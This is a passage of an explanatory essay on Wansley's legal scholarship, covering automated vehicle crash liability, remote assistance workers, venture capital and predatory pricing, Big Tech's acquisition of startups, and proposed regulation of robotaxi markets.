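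A rough calculation suggests that a very safe company could afford Wansley's rule. Suppose that over some distance human-driven cars have 100 crashes and robotaxis, at Waymo's rate, have 32. Suppose every crash involves two vehicles and the average cost is the same for both groups. Human drivers share the cost of each crash with the other vehicle's side, so on average they bear the equivalent of 50 full crashes. The robotaxi company bears the full cost of 32, which is less. But a company whose cars crashed as often as human drivers would bear the full cost of 100, twice what human drivers bear. The burden would fall mostly on companies with weaker technology, including startups that haven't yet had time to improve it.

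Congress has not passed a comprehensive liability statute for automated vehicles, so the states still decide who pays for a crash, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in May 2026.

### When people and machines share the driving

Contact responsibility is a rule for automated vehicles. With driver assistance, the manufacturer can blame the human driver for a crash. According to Fordham IPLJ, Tesla has escaped liability this way, even though many drivers tend to rely too much on Autopilot.

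In 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Federal investigators named both Autopilot and Huang's failure to respond as probable causes. They attributed his failure to respond to overreliance on the system and likely distraction by a phone game (Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024)). His family accused Tesla of repeatedly exaggerating what its technology could do. Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reported that the company settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start.

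Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who later wrote about robotaxis with Wansley, told Axios that it was "striking" for Tesla to go so far publicly and then settle. The settlement meant that no jury decided how to divide the blame between Huang and Tesla. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first fatal case of this kind to reach a jury trial, according to Marquette Law School.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Wansley and Geistfeld have an unpublished working paper called *Liability Crumple Zones*, a title that probably alludes to Elish's idea. The American Law and Economics Association selected the paper for its 2026 annual meeting, according to Wansley's curriculum vitae (2026).

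He also lists *Backroom Drivers*, an invited symposium essay that was due to appear in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2026. The title suggests it is about remote assistants, the workers who help an automated vehicle from a distance when its software can't handle a situation. They generally give the software guidance or approval, and the software still does the steering and braking.

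The legal position of remote workers is unclear. Some state laws define the automated driving system as the driver. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, a lawyer explains to Yoshida that this leaves open who is driving when a remote worker's advice changes what the car does. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens when bad advice leads to a loss. Contact responsibility would at least settle who pays if the car hits something, because the company would be liable whether the software or the worker made the mistake.

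In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, including nuTonomy's successor, Motional, about these workers. All seven refused to disclose how often the workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Only Waymo used workers overseas, who made up half of its remote assistance workforce. It required them to hold a local driver's licence but not an American one. Tesla was unusual in allowing its workers to drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

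Markey's staff also compared signal delays between cars and workers. At Waymo, the one-way delay averaged 150 milliseconds for workers in the US and 250 for those abroad. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a safe limit for giving advice. Advice is less sensitive to delay if the software really can reject bad suggestions.

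All the companies told Markey that it can. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Contact responsibility wouldn't apply to a mistake like this unless the car touched something, so preventing it would still depend on regulators and traffic law.

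## Startup finance, market power and robotaxis

Contact responsibility would cost companies with still-weak technology the most, and many of those are startups that depend on investors' money. Wansley's other line of research examines who funds startups, what the investors want and who ends up owning the companies. Between 2019 and 2025 he published seven main articles on the subject, four of them with co-authors.

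### Founders and their investors

A venture capital fund buys shares in many startups and expects most of them to fail or grow only modestly. It needs one or two to grow fast enough to make up for the rest. A founder has only one company, and this difference causes much of the conflict between founders and funds that Wansley writes about.

*Beach Money Exits* (2019) is Wansley's article on startup sales that investors fail to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder and a fund each own a fifth of a startup, and a buyer offers $50 million, which would give each of them $10 million. If they refuse, the startup has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so refusing is worth $20 million on average to each of them. The fund holds dozens of such bets and will want to refuse. The founder would have a 90% chance of getting nothing and may well prefer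 the $10 million, which is the kind of payout "beach money" refers to.

In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), Wansley and Brian Broughman looked at the same conflict from the investors' side. They argue that venture capitalists use their influence over a startup to persuade a cautious founder to gamble. In return, the investors may let the founder sell some shares early, keep the founder in the job when the company struggles, or soften the consequences for the founder if it fails. The older theory was that investors mainly monitor founders to stop them wasting money. Wansley's curriculum vitae lists a related empirical study in progress, *De-Risking the Founder*.

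Some technologies also take longer to develop than venture investors can wait. According to Lemley and Wansley's *Coopting Disruption* (2024), startups raise money every year or two, and venture funds have to sell their shares within about five to seven years of investing. Automated driving has taken much longer. nuTonomy started in 2013, and its successor missed a 2022 target for launching a commercial driverless service. That makes automated vehicle companies natural examples for *Moonshots*, Wansley's article on long projects. nuTonomy's investors didn't have to wait that long, because Delphi bought the company in 2017.

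Wansley's *Taming Unicorns* (2022) is about startups that stay private after passing $1 billion in value, which investors call unicorns. A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it makes money. Wansley and a Cardozo colleague soon described a strategy that benefits from this secrecy.

### Selling below cost

In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises its prices to monopoly levels and recovers what it lost. Economists at the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s that the strategy was irrational, because the predator has the most customers and so loses the most money, and its rivals can return when prices rise. In 1993, in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show at least a reasonable prospect that the predator would recover its losses.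 Plaintiffs have found this recovery, called recoupment, nearly impossible to prove, and they rarely win predatory pricing cases in the United States.

Wansley wrote *Venture Predation* (2023) with Samuel Weinstein, who had worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division before joining Cardozo. They argue that recoupment matters much less to a startup's early investors. In their account, venture capitalists give a startup enough cash to sell below cost, drive out rivals and dominate the market. The investors, and often the founders, then sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits. The early investors can make money this way even if the startup never earns those profits, as long as buyers think it might.

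Their main example is Uber, which raised around $24 billion from private investors and used it to lower fares and raise drivers' pay. Such subsidies make sense when a platform is new, because riders won't come without drivers, or drivers without riders. Uber continued them long after it had plenty of both. Its app was not clearly better than its rivals' and people could easily switch, so it had to compete on price. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public in 2019. Benchmark, a venture firm that had invested $9 million early on, made about $5.8 billion.

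Uber also spent over $2.5 billion on automated driving before giving up. Its founder, Travis Kalanick, called the technology "existential" for the company and later said that competitors would make Uber obsolete if it didn't innovate. Wansley and Weinstein think he simply understood that the business lost money and hoped to replace the drivers with software.

It isn't obvious that the law should stop any of this. For years, investors paid for other people's cheap rides, and if Uber had never managed to charge monopoly prices, its customers would only have gained. Wansley and Weinstein concede that the subsidised prices were fun, but argue that riders lose choices and innovations when rivals disappear, that a driver might buy a car counting on pay that can't last, and that the money could have gone into better technology. The point about drivers is fairly convincing, because they can lose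 money without having chosen to bet on Uber. Wasted capital is a weaker reason to apply antitrust law, since investors waste money in many legal ways.

Wansley and Weinstein want to abolish the recoupment requirement. Failing that, they would let a plaintiff satisfy it by proving that investors bought shares believing the company would recover its losses. They also support making large private companies disclose basic finances, so that rivals and their lenders can see that the low prices are unsustainable. A court would still have to decide when an ordinary launch subsidy had turned into predation. Even the founders may not know, because, according to Wansley and Weinstein, they can drift into the strategy after failing to build a better product.

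### Buying the competition

Uber overwhelmed an established industry, but no newcomer has done the same to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft, all more than twenty years old. *Coopting Disruption*, by Wansley and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, starts from the puzzle of why none has used a new technology to threaten them. Lemley and Wansley published the final version in 2025.

Large companies have good reasons not to invent things that replace their own products. A monopolist gains little if its customers switch from its old product to its new one. Its managers also tend to improve what customers already buy. Managers at a camera company, for example, would make a better camera but not a product that replaces cameras. Startups have no existing customers to protect, so they ought to overtake large companies regularly.

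Lemley and Wansley think the giants have learned to prevent this. They invest in promising startups, control their access to data and networks, and encourage regulation that makes it harder for small companies to compete. If a startup still becomes a threat, they buy it and put its people to work on their own products. Wansley had briefly raised the regulatory tactic in 2016, when he noted that Google might welcome a ban on testing Level 3 cars.

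Artificial intelligence is one of Lemley and Wansley's three cases, along with virtual reality and automated driving. In *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, a 2024 essay for *The New York Times*, they pointed to two AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, one of the first prominent AI startups. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and a counterweight to Google, then raised $13 billion, with Microsoft as its main backer. In *How Big Tech Coopts Disruption and What to Do About It*, a summary of the article that they wrote for ECGI, they noted that the Federal Trade Commission later announced a review of large companies' investments in AI startups.

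The OpenAI example looks weaker in late 2026, when OpenAI's models compete with Google's at the top of the market. Microsoft's money didn't stop OpenAI from becoming a rival to Google and probably helped. The money may still have made OpenAI less of a threat to Microsoft.

A broader difficulty is that large companies can be better at innovation, as Lemley and Wansley acknowledge. These companies have cheap capital, data and existing customers, and they can use one discovery in many products. Automated driving needed more than a decade of work and billions of dollars. Waymo grew out of Google's own project, and it's hard to see how an independent startup would have stayed funded for so long. Lemley and Wansley claim that consumers miss out on more fundamental inventions in the long run. That may be true, but nobody can observe the inventions that independent companies would have made.

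They would make it presumptively illegal for a dominant company to buy a startup that might compete with it. They would also stop such companies from denying data or network access to potential rivals, and extend a century-old law against serving on the boards of competitors. These rules would probably have allowed nuTonomy's sale, since Delphi was a parts supplier and not a tech monopoly.

Investors need a way to sell their shares, though, and a sale to a large company is often the easiest. Wansley, Broughman and Weinstein examined this problem in *No Exit* (2025). According to a summary of their research on Wansley's ProMarket author page, many startups have responded to stricter antitrust enforcement by staying private longer. This side effect is awkward for Wansley, because companies that stay private can also keep their finances secret for longer.

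### How robotaxis could become a monopoly

*Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley 2026) applies these worries about market power to automated driving. Wansley and Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, welcome robotaxis on the condition that governments regulate them early. Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco in late 2025, and by early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 trips a week.

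A robotaxi earns nothing while deadheading, the industry's term for driving empty to the next passenger. The more people use a network, the closer the next passenger is likely to be. If every mile costs $1 to drive, a fleet that is empty for 40% of its miles spends $1.67 for each mile with a passenger, while one that is empty for 20% spends $1.25. The company with fewer empty miles can charge less, attract more riders and reduce its empty miles again. Empty miles could still fall a lot, since even in dense San Francisco Waymo's cars were deadheading more than 40% of the time.

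Size also helps because a company can spread its largest expense, developing the software, over any number of cars. Smith and Wansley don't treat monopoly as inevitable, since cheaper sensors, privately owned automated vehicles and AI agents that shop around for rides could all keep the market competitive. But ride-hailing became a duopoly of Uber and Lyft in most US cities, and those companies can't raise fares too far while people have their own cars. If people sold their cars because they could use robotaxis instead, a monopoly could do much more harm.

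Regulating a few fleets is also easier than regulating millions of drivers. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, so making driving more expensive annoys nearly everyone. Robotaxi rules burden only a few companies, which are better able than individual drivers to follow complicated rules. Nevada, for example, requires a company that tests automated vehicles to have $5 million of insurance or the equivalent, while South Carolina requires ordinary motorists to have only $25,000 of cover for a single injury. As in his 2016 work, Wansley expects that the opportunity to regulate will disappear as the technology becomes popular.

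Rules that apply only to robotaxis could make them more expensive and push people back to private cars. Smith and Wansley would therefore prefer to charge every kind of travel for its externalities, and would single out robotaxis only where broader measures are impossible.

### The proposed rules

Any company with a safety permit could enter the market and run as many cars as it chose. Many cities have capped taxi numbers to limit congestion, but a cap on robotaxis would protect the company already operating. Competition may also make the technology safer. Engineers whose managers reject an idea can take it to a competitor, and if hackers ground one fleet, another can pick up the stranded passengers.

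Subscriptions would stay legal, but riders could cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part. Without this rule, a newcomer serving only part of a city would struggle to attract riders who had already paid for a service covering all of it. Smith and Wansley also suggest making a dominant company offer its rides through other companies' apps.

Everyone who requested the same trip under the same demand conditions would pay the same fare. Fares could still rise at rush hour, but companies couldn't use a rider's past choices to guess what they would pay. Smith and Wansley compare a rider who has given up a car to a farmer with perishable crops and access to only one railway. Once the crop is ready, the railway can take almost all of its value. An algorithm could identify riders without cars because they rarely turn down a fare.

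Smith and Wansley say that personalised fares have already helped increase Uber's profits. If so, riders are now paying back some of the subsidies that *Venture Predation* described.

Companies would report every fare to a regulator, who could check that similar trips cost about the same. This wouldn't stop a monopolist from raising all fares together, so Smith and Wansley want regulators to be able to set fares as a last resort. They hope the threat alone would be enough. Wansley's own account of entrenched industries gives some reason to doubt this, because a company that carries most of a city's passengers would be a formidable opponent.

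Some people keep a car partly in case they have to flee a hurricane or an earthquake. A robotaxi company has little reason to own vehicles that it would need only in a disaster, especially because most states ban price-gouging. California generally limits emergency price rises to 10%. Under the plan, officials would decide how large an emergency fleet the state needs and divide responsibility for it among companies by market share. The state could subsidise the extra vehicles. Evacuation rides would be free, and the government would reimburse the companies. Regular simulations would test the arrangements.

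Smith and Wansley favour charges for driving in city centres, variable tolls and market prices for parking to reduce congestion. These would apply to private cars too. San Francisco instead taxes ride-hailing and robotaxi fares at up to 3.25%, which gives private cars an advantage.

Robotaxis also record everyone they pass. Courts have issued warrants for the recordings, but a company might share more than it has to in order to stay on good terms with police officers, who have discretion over how to treat its cars after a crash or traffic violation. Smith and Wansley want rules on when a company can use sensitive data for purposes other than driving, including sharing it with the police or with an affiliated company such as Google or Amazon. They admit that enforcement would be hard and might depend on whistleblowers.

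### New York and the San Francisco blackout

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed robotaxi pilot programmes that would have needed local communities' approval and excluded New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February. Smith and Wansley responded in May with an essay in Vital City, *On what conditions should New York welcome robotaxis?*, which applied their plan to the state.

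They used a failure in San Francisco to show why emergency planning should come first. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation knocked out traffic lights in large parts of the city. Waymo had designed its software to check with a remote assistant before crossing a junction where the lights weren't working. The blackout produced so many requests that the assistants couldn't keep up. Many cars stopped in the street, some in junctions, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

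*Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter from Smith (2026) to three senators, says that a federal advisory committee had warned about this kind of problem a year earlier. Waymo said it had planned for individual signal failures but not for somewhat wider ones. Smith noted that the blackout affected only part of one city, with a couple of thousand automated vehicles. An earthquake could be far worse, particularly if it also cut off mobile phones.

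Smith and Wansley want New York's regulators to test companies' plans for hurricanes, riots and cyberattacks in advance. Companies would report crashes and mileage from everywhere they operate, and share video of serious crashes. Robotaxis would pay the city's congestion charge, and all vehicles for hire would pay a fee for each mile they drive between rides. A ban on personalised fares would cover Uber and Lyft as well as robotaxis. The Vital City essay is cautious about how much robotaxis can help a city with good public transport. They couldn't replace the Lexington Avenue subway, but they could help in areas where buses are infrequent.

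New York City has since become less welcoming. Waymo ran a fleet of eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn for seven months without incident, but Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration declined to renew the company's permits when they expired. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reported in August 2026 that this left the city with no robotaxis. Its author proposed that companies should buy or lease medallions (taxi permits) and serve neighbourhoods far from the subway. The author thought the city should bargain soon because Waymo needs New York more than the city needs it. A reader disagreed, arguing that Waymo has more demand elsewhere than it can meet and can wait until New Yorkers want what other cities have.

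Congress may take some of these choices away from states and cities through the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would override many state rules on automated driving. By May, a House committee had voted to advance the bill, but it still had to pass both chambers. Smith told the senators that its wording left unclear whether a state could still require an automated driving company to hold a driving licence, require robotaxis to be accessible to people with disabilities, or regulate a robotaxi service at all if the manufacturer ran it. The answer to the last question could determine whether states can adopt the rules on fares and emergency fleets.

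### Criticism and the case for lighter rules

The law professor Tal Zarsky reviewed *Regulating Robotaxis* in April 2026 for Jotwell, where academics recommend recent scholarship. Zarsky called it a must-read and shared its sense of urgency, but thought it should have covered delivery services, which could worsen some externalities and ease others, such as the safety problems associated with bicycles.

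Zarsky also thought that Smith and Wansley had overlooked a privacy benefit of robotaxis, whose passengers produce none of the data that modern cars collect about drivers. That data includes speeding, hard braking and even eyelid movements. Carmakers have reportedly shared driving data with brokers, and some drivers have paid higher insurance premiums as a result.

Even with reliable robotaxis, Zarsky expects many households to keep one car for emergencies and give up only their others. That would still be a remarkable change, and it would let the state manage with a smaller emergency fleet.

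There is a reasonable case for doing less. Many of the proposed rules deal with a monopoly that doesn't exist yet, and Waymo still competes with Uber, Lyft and private cars. Smith and Wansley acknowledge that personalised fares can help people with low incomes if a company offers them a discount. And if Waymo's crash record holds up, a city that spends years negotiating conditions will have more injuries in the meantime.

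Arizona has taken the lighter approach. A company must give the state a plan for how the police can deal with its vehicles and acknowledge in writing that the vehicles meet certain legal requirements. The state attracted a lot of testing and was one of the first two with a commercial robotaxi service. But one of Uber's test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018, before the state had its current statute. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash if they had asked Uber more about how it monitored its safety drivers.

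Some of the rules could also help the market leader. Transparent fares would let Waymo see and match a challenger's prices. A challenger will probably have to subsidise its rides heavily at first, and the antitrust reforms in *Venture Predation* would make those subsidies legally riskier. The challenger would have a good defence while it was small, but its investors might still worry about the legal risk if it succeeded. Rules that become stricter as a company's market share grows would burden newcomers less, and the emergency fleet proposal already works this way.
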